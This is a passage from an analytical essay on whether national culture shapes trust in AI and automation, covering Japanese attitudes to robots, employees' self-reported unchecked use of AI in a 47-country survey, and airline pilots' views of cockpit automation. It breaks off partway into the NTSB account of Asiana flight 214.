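A reasonable guess is that people in emerging economies really are more willing to trust AI, by about 7 to 12 points. The 12-point estimate adjusts for yes-saying, and the 7-point estimate also adjusts for the surplus of graduates. Shifted intercepts could raise or lower either estimate. Under the earlier assumptions about how attitude affects behavior, a gap of this size would lead people in emerging economies to follow about 1 to 1.5 percentage points more of an AI's wrong outputs.

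## Robots in Japan: reputation, questionnaires and behavior

Japan ranked 46th of 47 countries in willingness to trust AI in Gillespie and colleagues' survey, yet for decades it has been known as the country fondest of robots. Both the ranking and the reputation could be accurate, because a robot that greets visitors has little in common with software that screens job applicants. Researchers have tested the reputation with questionnaires, reaction-time tests and games played for money, and the results differ by method.

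### Where the reputation comes from

The usual explanation begins with religion. According to The American Interest's *Robots of the Rising Sun* (2010), followers of Shinto, Japan's native religion, believe that vital forces called *kami* inhabit trees, rocks and animals, as well as things people make, such as dolls, cars and robots. On this view, a robot belongs to the living world. Writers often add that Buddhism separates mind from matter less sharply than Western thought does, and that a devout Jew, Christian or Muslim might think building a machine in the human image usurps God's role. In the popular MIT Media Lab essay *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not*, the writer remembers a Japanese professor arguing for the Shinto explanation at a Honda Foundation meeting in the late 1980s.

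Fiction is also part of the explanation. Astro Boy, the hero of a Japanese comic that began in 1951, is a robot who has feelings and fights crime. The word "robot" comes from a 1921 Czech play in which the machines revolt, and Western films have repeated that plot ever since.

The Japanese government has also promoted robots, mainly because the population is aging and politicians have discouraged immigration. Its 2007 plan, Innovation 25, set aside $26 billion over ten years for robot technology. In surveys by the economy ministry, elderly people most wanted care from their own children, then from robots, then from foreign workers. As The American Interest points out, that ranking may reflect feelings about foreigners as much as about robots.

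Historians and anthropologists reply that policy and publicity helped create the image. *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'* (Šabanović, 2014) describes the 2005 World Expo in Aichi, where over 22 million visitors could see about a hundred robots cleaning, giving directions and minding children. At the entrance to the robot pavilion, the organizers displayed *karakuri*, mechanical dolls from the seventeenth to nineteenth centuries, as the ancestors of modern robots. But the dolls had fallen into relative obscurity until the 1960s, when people began citing them as proof that Japanese technology didn't depend on foreign inventions. In the 1930s, popular pictures in Japan showed robots as threatening machines from abroad. *The making of national robot history in Japan* (Kovacic) likewise describes how companies and government built a "lineage" for the country's robots.

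Publicity of this kind can affect trust directly. *Staging the Robot*, based on 14 months of fieldwork in Japanese and British robotics laboratories, describes how promoters present care robots as already reliable, safe and efficient, often without considering the views of the people expected to use them.

The critics' history weakens the idea that Japan's positive attitude toward robots is ancient. It doesn't show that Japanese people dislike robots, because an attitude can be real and popular even if it came from a government campaign or an invented tradition. The evidence for a religious cause is also thin. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, report that Japanese researchers they had interviewed often cited Shinto as a reason for the country's acceptance of robots, but none admitted to believing that objects have spirits.

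Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn tested the religious explanation more directly in *Differences on Social Acceptance of Humanoid Robots between Japan and the UK*, an online survey of 100 people in each country. They asked whether developing humanoid robots is blasphemous and whether it belongs to a field that humans should not study. If religion explained the difference between the countries, the British should have agreed more, but the two groups scored about the same. Religious commitment also did not correlate with any of the survey's measures of acceptance. This second result is weaker evidence because it relies on one question about having "nothing to do with religion or faith", and someone can absorb a religious habit of thought without being religious.

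*Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2022) found that belief in spirits in nature was related to how readily people attribute minds to robots. Shinto could influence views of robots through this belief, but only two of the 270 people in the first experiment were Japanese, and people can believe that a robot has a mind without liking it.

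### Questionnaires about robots

Many international comparisons use the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale, which Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues developed in Japanese in the early 2000s. People rate 14 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Six are about interacting with robots ("I would feel paranoid talking with a robot"), five about their influence on society ("I am concerned that robots would be a bad influence on children") and three about robots with emotions ("I feel comforted being with robots that have emotions"). Higher scores mean a more negative attitude, so researchers reverse the scoring of favorably worded statements, such as the one about comfort.

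An early comparison went against the reputation. *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005) gave the scale to 53 Japanese people, 24 Dutch people and 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands, most of them students. The Japanese were significantly more worried about robots' influence on society. The groups didn't differ on the other two parts of the scale.

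A later, larger study, *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007), included 467 people of seven nationalities. About half were recruited at universities and similar institutions, and the other half from online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog.

| Nationality | People | From Aibo communities | Interaction | Social influence | Emotions |
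|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 63% | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| United Kingdom | 58 | 50% | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 135 | 60% | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Netherlands | 41 | 32% | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 109 | 38% | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 44 | 55% | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| Mexico | 21 | 24% | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

The scores reported by Bartneck and colleagues support little of their conclusion that the Japanese worry about robots' effects on society, and particularly about robots' emotional side. On social influence, the Japanese were the third least negative of the seven groups and differed significantly only from the Germans, who were more negative. On emotions, the Japanese had the most negative average, but again only their difference from the Germans was significant, and barely so.

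The table has other problems. Members of Aibo communities were much more positive about robots, and they made up 63% of the American sample but only 24% of the Mexican one, so the difference between those countries is partly a difference between hobbyists and students. A separate breakdown in the paper gives the two groups of Japanese respondents interaction scores of 3.23 and 2.07, which can't both be right if the Japanese average is 1.75.

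National differences in how readily people agree with statements could also explain some of the pattern. Agreement counts as a negative attitude on the statements about social influence, but as a positive one on those about emotions. People who tend to agree would therefore look worried about society and comfortable with emotional robots, and people who tend not to agree would look the opposite. The two sets of scores do run in opposite directions across the seven nationalities, with a correlation of about −0.87. The Mexicans are at one end, consistent with signs in the 47-country survey that Mexicans tend to agree with statements, and the Japanese are near the other. Seven data points are too few to be sure, but the high Japanese score on emotions may come from reluctance to agree with statements.

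Later studies found the Japanese somewhat more favorable. In Nomura and colleagues' survey, the British had clearly more negative feelings about humanoid robots, and nationality accounted for about 11% of the variation in these feelings. Positive expectations didn't differ between the countries overall. Among Japanese people in their twenties, those who expected more good from humanoids also tended to have more negative feelings about them (a correlation of 0.38). They may have been ambivalent, or some may have agreed with statements regardless of their content.

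Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, ran two online experiments, each with about 80 Dutch and 80 Japanese participants. In the first, with younger adults, the Japanese were less negative overall (38.0 against 43.6, out of 70), most clearly about robots with emotions. In the second, with older adults, the Japanese were less negative about interaction (11.7 against 14.2, out of 30) but not about emotions, and the overall difference wasn't statistically significant. The totals printed for the second experiment are 36.3 for the Japanese and 36.1 for the Dutch. Based on the differences on the separate parts, the Dutch total should be about 2 points higher than the Japanese one, so one of these figures is probably a misprint.

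Dropout adds to the uncertainty. Diana and colleagues excluded 210 of their 389 Japanese recruits because of incomplete data, compared with 60 of 280 Dutch recruits. If people who are less favorable toward robots are more likely to abandon a study about them, the remaining sample would overstate how favorably Japanese people view robots.

These studies compare the Dutch and the Japanese three times. In 2005 the Japanese were more negative about robots' social influence, in 2007 the two groups didn't differ significantly on anything, and in 2022 the Japanese were less negative about emotions in one experiment and about interaction with robots in the other. If the Japanese were strongly and generally fond of robots, the results would have been more consistent. The researchers also report no test of measurement invariance between countries, so even the differences they found may partly come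 from translation.

### Reaction-time tests

A Japanese person who knows that Japan has a reputation for loving robots might give the expected answer on a questionnaire. Some researchers therefore use the implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort things into categories.

Participants first sort pictures of robots and humans by pressing one of two keys, and then sort good and bad words with the same keys. Next the pictures and words come mixed together, with one key for robots and bad words and the other for humans and good words. Finally the researchers swap the pairing, so that robots share a key with good words. People respond faster when the things that share a key seem to belong together. The score is

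*D* = (average time when robots share a key with good words − average time when robots share a key with bad words) ÷ standard deviation of the response times

If someone averages 850 milliseconds with the robot–good pairing and 760 with the robot–bad pairing, and the standard deviation is 300, *D* is 0.3. Scores run from −2 to 2. By convention, 0.15 is a slight preference for humans, 0.35 a moderate one and 0.65 a strong one.

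MacDorman and colleagues gave such tests to 479 faculty members at Indiana University and 237 at Osaka University. Since 95% of the Osaka participants were men, compared with 52% of those at Indiana, the fairest comparison is between men. On the questionnaire, Japanese men felt a little warmer toward robots (0.94 against 0.42, on a scale from −5 to 5) and preferred people to robots less strongly (1.76 against 2.23, where 3 is the strongest preference). But on the reaction-time test, men at both universities had the same score, 0.40, which means they associated pleasant words more strongly with humans than with robots.

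A second test paired robots and humans with pictures of weapons. Both faculties linked weapons more closely with robots than with humans, and the link was stronger among American men (0.23) than among Japanese men (0.15). To explain the difference, MacDorman and colleagues suggest that Americans may think of military robots, because American funding has gone more into defense while Japan has invested heavily in social robots.

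Diana and colleagues also found no clear national difference. In the younger groups, the Japanese had a weaker preference for humans over robots than the Dutch (0.19 against 0.33), but in the older groups their preference was slightly stronger (0.29 against 0.25). A version with computer-drawn avatars instead of robots showed no significant national difference either.

The evidence is mixed on whether Japanese people say they like robots more than they actually do. Dutch participants who gave more negative answers about robots also had a stronger implicit preference for humans, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.31. For Japanese participants the correlations were close to zero, which would fit a gap between what they say and what they feel. But MacDorman and colleagues, who had expected a larger mismatch between stated and implicit attitudes in Japan, found the larger mismatch among the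 Americans, on the question of how threatening robots are.

The test also has limits. It can pick up associations that people have absorbed from films or news but don't endorse. It also compares robots with humans, so someone who likes robots a great deal but likes people more will still get a positive *D*. Neither research team checked whether the scores predict how people behave with a machine.

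### Games against a human or a machine

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) measured behavior in an experiment. It compared 600 people recruited in Japan with 604 Americans from an earlier study by the same researchers. Each person played one game, once, for real money, against either another person or an AI.

In the Trust Game, the first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or cooperate and let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with none for the first player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time. Both do better if they cooperate than if neither does, but each earns more by defecting, at least when they expect the other to cooperate. The researchers programmed the AI to cooperate as often as people in the same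 country and role had.

| Share who cooperated | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI | US, with a human | US, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Game, first player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust Game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

The large difference is among second players in the Trust Game. Americans were less than half as likely to share with a cooperative AI as with a cooperative human, while the Japanese treated the two more alike. Their feelings afterward fit these choices, with Japanese participants who had taken advantage of an AI rating their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

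Karpus and colleagues overstate their findings when they write that exploitation of machines is absent in Japan. Japanese second players shared less often with the AI than with a human, by 10 percentage points, and across both games the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it observed. The evidence better supports the conclusion that the drop was smaller in Japan than in the United States. That conclusion still rests mainly on the second players, and each group had only about 70 of them because a second player chooses only when the first has cooperated. The contrast went the same way in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it was too uncertain to confirm among people who expected the other player to cooperate.

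The second player's choice to share with a machine also measures fairness or generosity rather than trust. That player already knows that the AI has cooperated, so they have nothing to predict or check and can't be let down. Karpus and colleagues say that they studied machines acting for someone else, such as another person's self-driving car, and not tools that people use for their own goals.

The first player's choice is much closer to trust, because that player depends on a machine that might not share. In this role, 79% of participants in Japan and 78% in the United States cooperated. Cooperating earns more points on average than the safe 30 if the AI shares more than about 43% of the time (30 ÷ 70), and it shared 66% of the time in Japan and 75% in the United States. Most people in both countries therefore chose well, and the Japanese participants showed no sign of excessive trust.

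Someone who feels guilty about exploiting a machine might also feel awkward about overruling it, but a person can treat a machine fairly and still check everything it produces. The games didn't test this link, because the AI never gave anyone an answer that could be wrong.

### The kind of robot and experience with robots

Studies probably disagree partly because people picture different things when they read the word "robot". In MacDorman and colleagues' sample, people who weren't familiar with robots felt warmer toward them than people who were (1.53 against 0.45). Those who weren't familiar with robots may have pictured film characters, while the others may have pictured a programmable arm in a laboratory. Someone may feel nothing for such an arm and still enjoy working with it.

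Among the 230 members of Aibo communities in Bartneck and colleagues' study, however, those who had interacted with the robot dog were less negative about interacting with robots and about robots' social influence. They were not less negative about robots with emotions. Owning an Aibo made no further difference. Those who had interacted with the dog may simply have sought it out because they already liked robots.

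Experience with robots is a poor explanation for whatever is distinctive about Japan. Male faculty at Osaka reported more encounters with robots than male faculty at Indiana (11.8 against 7.0, counting everything from reading an article to building a robot), and they felt warmer toward robots. Across the whole sample, however, people more familiar with robots felt less warmth toward them. Researchers have also used exposure to explain opposite findings, so it doesn't predict either one. Bartneck and colleagues suggest that the Japanese are more worried because they know robots' shortcomings, while Diana and colleagues suggest that they are more at ease because robots have become a normal part of life.

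Diana and colleagues compared humanlike robots with machinelike ones and found no overall difference in implicit preference. Only the younger Dutch group showed a slight preference for the humanlike robots.

The best-supported national difference is that people in Japan are less inclined than Americans to take advantage of a cooperative machine. Japanese people may also describe robots a little more warmly, depending on the robot, the question and the country of comparison, but their implicit preference for humans is about the same as elsewhere. None of this is a reason to expect them to follow more of a machine's errors. Testing that requires a task in which the machine's output can be wrong, such as deciding how much of an AI's draft to keep.

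## Unchecked use of AI at work, by employees' own account

In their 47-country survey, Gillespie and colleagues asked employees whether they check what AI gives them, which the games and reaction-time tests could not measure. Of the 32,352 respondents with jobs, 73% used AI at work at least occasionally, and 66% of those users had at some point relied on AI output without evaluating it. The same people also rated their trust in AI at work, which allows a rough test of whether people who trust AI more check it less. These self-reports can't show what employees actually did or whether the unchecked output was wrong.

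### What employees report

| How often AI users at work had… | Never | Rarely | Sometimes or more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put in less effort because they could rely on AI | 28% | 21% | 51% |
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 34% | 24% | 42% |
| Made mistakes because of AI | 44% | 25% | 31% |
| Avoided revealing that they had used AI | 39% | 19% | 42% |
| Presented AI content as their own | 45% | 16% | 39% |
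| Used AI without knowing if it was allowed | 44% | 18% | 38% |
| Used AI in arguably inappropriate ways | 53% | 16% | 31% |
| Put copyrighted material into an AI tool | 51% | 15% | 34% |
| Put company information into a public AI tool | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| Broken policies or guidelines on AI | 56% | 13% | 31% |
| Seen or heard of others using AI inappropriately | 37% | 20% | 43% |

The 66% combines the 42% who had relied on unevaluated output at least sometimes with the 24% who answered "rarely". KPMG's *The age of Intelligence* (2025), a companion report for business leaders, states without qualification that 66% of employees rely on AI output without evaluating it, which implies that even those who rarely did so do it habitually.

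A count of people who have ever left AI output unchecked is also more likely to include frequent users. If everyone leaves one output in twenty unchecked, someone who uses AI once a month has a 46% chance of leaving at least one unchecked in a year (1 − 0.95¹²), while someone who uses it once a week has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²).

The question doesn't specify the stakes either. Of these employees, 45% use voice assistants such as Siri for work. A reminder rarely needs checking, so unchecked output doesn't always mean too little scrutiny.

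Gillespie and colleagues also asked five questions about how critically people engage with AI. The most concrete was how often they check the accuracy of AI output before using it. Of those who answered, 56% did so most of the time or always, 40% rarely or sometimes, and 4% never. The other four questions covered evaluating the output, considering the tool's limitations, thinking about ethical implications, and reflecting on whether the use was appropriate. Between 46% and 51% did each of these most of the time or always.

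About 44% of employees say they don't verify AI output most of the time, and 42% say they at least sometimes rely on output they haven't evaluated. These answers agree better than the headline figure of two thirds suggests. If employees describe themselves accurately, just over two fifths is a fairer estimate of how many regularly leave AI output unchecked.

### Trust and checking among individuals

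Gillespie and colleagues then modeled which characteristics are associated with critical engagement among employees whose organizations use AI. With the other characteristics held equal, employees one standard deviation higher in AI literacy (self-rated knowledge and ability) were 0.41 standard deviations higher in critical engagement. The corresponding differences were −0.24 for trust in AI at work, +0.21 for having seen performance benefits, +0.11 for governance of AI at the workplace, and +0.06 for having experienced negative effects.

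The −0.24 is the survey's most direct evidence that trust goes with less scrutiny. It compares people with equal literacy and equal experience of benefits, however, and in practice those who trust AI more also tend to score higher on both. Trust at work correlates at 0.53 with experiencing benefits, and at between 0.23 and 0.45 with knowledge, self-rated ability and training. In a model like this one, the plain correlation between trust and critical engagement is roughly the sum of each coefficient multiplied by that characteristic's correlation with trust. Taking 0.45 for literacy and leaving out the two weakest predictors gives

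−0.24 + (0.41 × 0.45) + (0.21 × 0.53) = 0.06

Using 0.23 for literacy gives −0.03. Both results are close to zero, so employees who trust AI more probably report about as much checking as everyone else. Employees report less checking when their trust in AI is higher than their literacy and good experiences would predict.

The causal direction is also uncertain. People who check AI output find errors, and finding errors can lower trust. Between 2022 and 2024, trust in AI at work fell by a meaningful amount in 10 of 17 countries, including a drop from 77% to 56% in Brazil. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that employees had run into made-up answers and adjusted their expectations. They also warn against drawing causal conclusions from the model, because every answer comes from one questionnaire filled in at one time.

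### What the model predicts for countries

If the individual coefficients also held between countries, they would predict the difference in critical engagement between emerging and advanced economies. In emerging economies, 63% of employees trust AI at work, compared with 45% in advanced ones, a gap of about 0.46 standard deviations when converted in the same way as the general trust gap. The gap is 0.46 for AI knowledge and 0.62 for self-rated ability, which gives an average of 0.54 for literacy. These figures are approximate, and those for literacy and benefits describe all adults rather than employees.

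| | Emerging | Advanced | Gap (standard deviations) | Coefficient | Predicted effect on critical engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI at work | 63% | 45% | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.11 |
| AI literacy | 64% and 74% | 46% and 51% | 0.54 | +0.41 | +0.22 |
| Benefits experienced | 82% | 65% | 0.53 | +0.21 | +0.11 |
| Governance at work | 70% | 54% | 0.42 | +0.11 | +0.05 |

Higher trust predicts less critical engagement with AI, while higher literacy predicts more, and the effect of literacy is twice as large. Together they predict that employees in emerging economies engage more critically by 0.11 standard deviations, which would mean about 4 percentage points more people doing so most of the time. Adding benefits and governance raises the prediction to 0.27 standard deviations, or about 11 points. Employees in one country can therefore trust AI more than those in another without checking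 it less.

The prediction depends heavily on self-rated literacy. The predicted effects of trust and literacy cancel out if the true literacy gap is only 0.27 standard deviations (0.11 ÷ 0.41), and the gap on the survey's short factual test was about 0.25. If that test accurately measures how much more people in emerging economies know about AI, trust and literacy together predict practically no difference. The test is too crude to settle the matter, and the coefficient of 0.41 applies to self-rated literacy, but the calculation does not support the idea that higher trust in emerging economies must lead to less scrutiny.

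### What employees in six countries report

Gillespie and colleagues don't publish critical engagement separately for emerging and advanced economies, so the prediction has no exact counterpart in their published figures. Figures on unchecked reliance are available for individual countries. The figures for India, China, Australia and New Zealand come from national profiles by Gillespie and colleagues, the British figure from KPMG (2025), and the American figure from a separate KPMG release (2025). Like the 66%, all six seem to include people who answered "rarely".

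| | Trust in AI (1–7) | Self-rated ability to use AI (1–7) | Relied on AI output at work without evaluating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 5.2 | 5.5 | 81% |
| China | 5.0 | 5.3 | 78% |
| United Kingdom | 3.9 | 4.2 | 58% |
| United States | 3.8 | 4.4 | 58% |
| Australia | 3.6 | 4.2 | 57% |
| New Zealand | 3.6 | 4.2 | 51% |

The six countries in the table fall into two clusters, so they are not six independent cases. India and China are among the six most enthusiastic countries in the survey, and the other four in the table are rich and English-speaking. The pattern appears to fit what the worry about trust predicts and to be the reverse of what the model predicts. But self-rated ability separates the clusters as cleanly as trust does, although among individuals, people who rate their ability higher tend to engage more critically.

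The global figure of 66% allows a rough guess at the gap between emerging and advanced economies overall. In the survey, 15% of employees in emerging economies and 35% in advanced ones never use AI at work, which suggests that a little under half of the users surveyed work in emerging economies. If all advanced economies averaged 56%, as these four do, emerging economies would have to average about 77% to produce the global figure, a gap of about 21 points.

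Trust could explain only a small part of that. If trust affected unchecked reliance as strongly as it affects critical engagement, the trust gap of 0.46 standard deviations would account for about 4 points.

Frequency of use could explain more. Among employees who use AI at work, 28% use it daily in emerging economies and 18% in advanced ones. Suppose again that everybody leaves one output in twenty unchecked, and that the survey's five frequency categories correspond to 2, 5, 12, 50 and 230 outputs a year. Then 61% of users in emerging economies and 51% in advanced ones would have relied on unchecked output within a year. Frequency of use alone would therefore account for half of the estimated gap.

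Pressure may also contribute. In emerging economies, 56% of employees worry about being left behind if they don't use AI, compared with 42% in advanced ones. Across all employees, those under more strain at work also report more complacent use, with a correlation of 0.31. Employees may skip a check to meet a deadline even when they don't trust the output.

Reported mistakes are even harder to interpret. In both India and China, 73% of AI users reported making mistakes at work because of AI, compared with 59% in Gillespie and colleagues' Australian profile and 46% in their New Zealand profile. But people can only report mistakes that somebody noticed, so employees would report few if neither they nor their colleagues ever checked. In Gillespie and colleagues' Chinese profile, inaccurate results are the most commonly experienced harm from AI, reported by 62%, so many people there evidently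 do notice when AI gets things wrong.

### Why trained employees report more of both

Employees with AI training report more complacent and inappropriate use than those without (63% against 46%). They are also more likely to say they engage critically most of the time or always (53% against 40%). Frequent use of AI at work is a strong predictor of complacent use. After Gillespie and colleagues adjusted for frequency, a difference between the two groups remained, though training accounted for only about 3% of the variation in complacent use.

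The two results conflict less than they appear to, because their thresholds differ. Gillespie and colleagues would count someone who checks nine outputs in ten both as engaging critically "most of the time" and as having relied, at least rarely, on an output without evaluating it.

The measure of complacent use also includes other kinds of behavior. The overall figure of 56% matches the average of all eleven items in the first table, including one about having seen or heard of *other people* misusing AI. Several more items concern rules and disclosure, which have little to do with accuracy. Trained employees may report more breaches only because they are better at recognizing them. Employees who say that their organization bans generative AI report the most rule-breaking, such as uploading sensitive information (67%), followed by those with a policy guiding its use (56%) and those with no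 policy (33%). Employees with no policy have fewer rules to break, and employees are unlikely to report breaking rules they don't know about. Without separate figures for each item, it isn't clear that training is associated with more unchecked reliance.

Another possible explanation is yes-saying, the tendency to agree with survey questions regardless of content. It would raise reports of both lapses and checking, because all these questions ask "how often". Combining countries could have a similar effect, since training is more common in emerging economies. But if reported complacent use were 20 points higher there among both trained and untrained employees, that would explain only about 4 points of the 17-point gap between the two groups.

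Gillespie and colleagues favor explanations based on employees' behavior. Trained employees may have formed bad habits before their employers set rules, may trust AI too much, or may feel that their expertise entitles them to decide what to check. These explanations are plausible, but they are needed only if the difference in unchecked reliance is real.

### Who admits to not checking

Gillespie and colleagues kept the survey anonymous, but they caution that people may still have understated their complacent use of AI. The desire to make a good impression, known as social desirability bias, would lead people to underreport unchecked use and overreport verification, so employees probably scrutinize AI output less than either set of answers implies.

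The comparison between countries depends on whether the bias is equally strong everywhere. Suppose that 77% of AI users in both groups of countries have relied on unchecked output, and that everyone in emerging economies who has done so admits it. To produce the 56% reported in the four advanced economies, 27% of the users there who had relied on unchecked output would have to deny it. That is a lot for an anonymous survey, but if frequency of use explains half the gap, a much smaller difference in candor would explain the rest.

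Workplace norms give some reason to expect such a difference. Among employees whose organizations use AI, 73% in emerging economies say people at work are encouraged to use it, compared with 54% in advanced ones. Where managers praise AI use, relying on its output may seem efficient rather than lazy, so employees have less reason to hide it. The same could apply to presenting AI content as one's own, which 87% of AI users in China report, compared with 43% in Gillespie and colleagues' profile of New Zealand. These norms could come from employers as easily as from national culture.

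Trained employees report both more checking and more lapses. Social desirability can't explain this, because a wish to look careful would make people report fewer lapses. It could explain part of the gap between countries, but the published answers don't show how much. A list experiment could help measure this. Respondents see several statements and report only how many apply to them, and a random half of the sample also sees a statement about leaving AI output unchecked. The difference between the two halves' average counts estimates the share of people who have done so, without anyone having to admit it individually.

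## Airline pilots and cockpit automation in 12 nations

Employees in different countries do different jobs with different AI tools, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in their answers is due to country. Airline pilots are easier to compare because they do the same job, fly similar aircraft, train to international standards and have worked with automation for decades. One might therefore expect national differences among them to be small.

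Sherman, Helmreich and Merritt (1997) found large national differences in airline pilots' attitudes toward automation. In *National culture and flight deck automation*, they asked 5,879 pilots from 12 nations whether they agreed with 11 statements about automation. Agreement differed between nations by 53% on average, with the largest differences on statements about preference and enthusiasm for automation. The range across nations was about four times the range across airlines.

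If the 53% is the gap in percentage points between the most and least favorable nations, it is about the same as the 54-point gap between Nigeria and Finland in the 47-country survey. If opinion is evenly divided overall, a 53-point gap is about 1.4 standard deviations. Under the same assumptions as earlier, pilots from the most favorable nation would follow about 7 percentage points more of a machine's wrong outputs than pilots from the least favorable one. That difference would matter in a cockpit if the attitudes are real and carry over into flying.

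### Which nations favor automation

In *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues from the same research group later ranked more countries on a scale that combined how much pilots prefer automation with how much they say they rely on it. Pilots in Switzerland, Norway and Sweden scored lowest, and those in Brazil, Mexico and Korea highest.

Helmreich and colleagues connect this ranking with power distance, the acceptance of unequal power. They measured it by asking pilots how captains should lead and whether junior crew members should question them. Pilots from countries with high power distance were more positive about automation and more likely to say they would use it under all circumstances. The researchers suggest that pilots in some cultures may treat the computer as a high-status crew member whom nobody questions.

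Seventeen countries appear in both the power distance and automation rankings, and the rank correlation between the two rankings is 0.76. But this correlation comes from a difference between two groups of countries. The seven countries with the highest power distance (Cyprus, Malaysia, Mexico, Korea, Brazil, Taiwan and the Philippines) are also the seven most favorable to automation. Within those seven the correlation is −0.04, and within the other ten, which are mostly Western, it is 0.18. Philippine pilots have the highest power distance of the 17 but are less favorable to automation than pilots in five of the other six countries in their group. Swiss pilots are the least favorable of all, although eight countries have lower power distance than Switzerland.

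Any other difference between the two groups of countries would therefore explain the result just as well. National wealth might explain it, or the way airlines recruit and train pilots. Individualism might too, since pilots who value their independence may resent a machine that takes decisions away from them.

### Nation or airline

The four-to-one ratio between the range across nations and the range across airlines is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a range tends to grow with the number of things compared. If nations and airlines varied equally, the range across 12 nations would, on average, be about 2.9 times the range across two airlines and 1.4 times the range across five. A ratio of four is strong evidence for national differences if many airlines were compared, but much weaker evidence if there were only two or three.

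Chan and Harris (2019), in *Third-Culture Kid Pilots and Multi-Cultural Identity Effects on Pilots’ Attitudes*, raise a related objection to the group's wider dataset, which covered 36 airlines in 23 countries and 13 types of aircraft. Most countries were represented by only one or two airlines, so apparent national differences may reflect differences between employers. Pilots of aircraft with poorer automation may also like automation less, wherever they come from.

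Chan and Harris avoided this problem by surveying pilots at a single large airline based in Hong Kong. They grouped 106 pilots by upbringing instead of passport: 47 Western, 21 Asian and 38 who had grown up between cultures.

| Average answer, from 1 to 5 | Western | Between cultures | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for automation | 2.82 | 3.13 | 3.29 |
| Reliance on automation, by their own account | 3.28 | 3.33 | 3.25 |
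| "My company expects me to always use automation" | 3.28 | 3.53 | 4.30 |
| Preference for hierarchical command | 1.79 | 1.85 | 2.11 |

Asian pilots liked automation more than Western pilots did, by a little over a third of a standard deviation, but did not report relying on it more. If that result is right, the difference in preference doesn't extend even to self-reported reliance. But with only 21 Asian pilots, the study could easily have missed a difference of about 0.4 points in reliance, and only about 3% of the airline's pilots took part. The test for preference also treated each pilot's four answers as if they came from four different people, which makes the difference in preference look more certain than it is.

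The largest difference on the questionnaire between the Asian and Western pilots concerned the company's expectations, although they all worked for the same company. Chan and Harris think the difference probably reflects culture. Career history could also explain it. Only 14% of the Asian pilots had flown for another airline, compared with 94% of the Western pilots, so the Asian pilots may have absorbed this airline's policy more thoroughly.

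### What pilots learn to say

Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist at the University of California, San Diego, who studies flight crews, doubts that such questionnaires measure pilots' experience of automation at all. *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, a draft from his group, describes repeating part of a well-known 1989 survey of American pilots ten years later. The answers had hardly changed, even though the airline and aircraft were different and the pilots were more used to automation.

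To find out why, the researchers interviewed pilots at another American airline who were about to train on the Airbus A320 and had not yet flown it. These pilots already believed that an automated airplane does everything and leaves the pilot with nothing to do, which makes flying easier but causes skills to fade. Those who had never flown an automated airplane raised the same concerns as those who had.

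The researchers then used the newcomers' beliefs to predict how 562 experienced Boeing 757 and 767 pilots would answer a questionnaire. They expected answers to cluster around one position when the shared beliefs supported it, and to split into two groups when those beliefs conflicted. For example, a pilot asked about losing flying skills might agree because automation makes people rusty, or disagree out of professional pride. Nine of their ten predictions were correct.

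Someone guessing between two equally likely patterns would score that well only about 1% of the time. But the researchers had already seen the answers when they made the predictions, and they counted even a slight split as a success. They also drew on what they knew about airline training and pilots' self-image, so they could have found a reason for almost any pattern. The interviews are more convincing than the score, because pilots who had never flown the airplane couldn't have been describing their own experience of it.

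Pilots may still act on beliefs they picked up from colleagues. A pilot who has learned to say that the computer is usually right might check it less as a result. Hutchins's argument doesn't rule out that attitudes affect conduct, but it means we can't assume a survey alone will show whether they do. It also suggests that national differences could come from airlines, which teach pilots how to talk about automation. According to the draft, some American airlines replaced a policy of "We bought it, you'll use it" with one that let pilots choose how much automation to use.

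Boeing commissioned a 2002 review of the wider research on culture from Hutchins, Barbara Holder and the airline captain Alejandro Pérez, according to UC San Diego's *A white paper for Boeing*. The three concluded that the industry lacked the observations needed to connect what pilots say with what they do in the cockpit.

Collecting such observations is feasible. In 1997 and 1998, Helmreich and colleagues sent observers on about 320 normal flights at three airlines to record hazards, errors and how crews responded. *The "Good" Pilot* (Holder, 2025) draws on flights observed at airlines across Europe, Asia, Oceania and the Americas. To test whether attitudes matter, researchers would also need questionnaire answers from the observed pilots and a record of how often each one checked the automation. They would need several airlines per country to distinguish national habits from company rules.

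### Asiana flight 214

Without such data, people often turn to accidents for evidence about culture. On July 6, 2013, a Boeing 777 flown by the South Korean airline Asiana hit a seawall just short of the runway in San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. Within days, commentators asked whether Korean culture was to blame, and National Geographic (2013) quoted the pilot Patrick Smith, who was not involved in the flight and strongly doubted it.

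The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) gives this sequence:

1. The crew were landing by sight in clear weather and got too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that instead started a climb, because the airplane was below an altitude set earlier.
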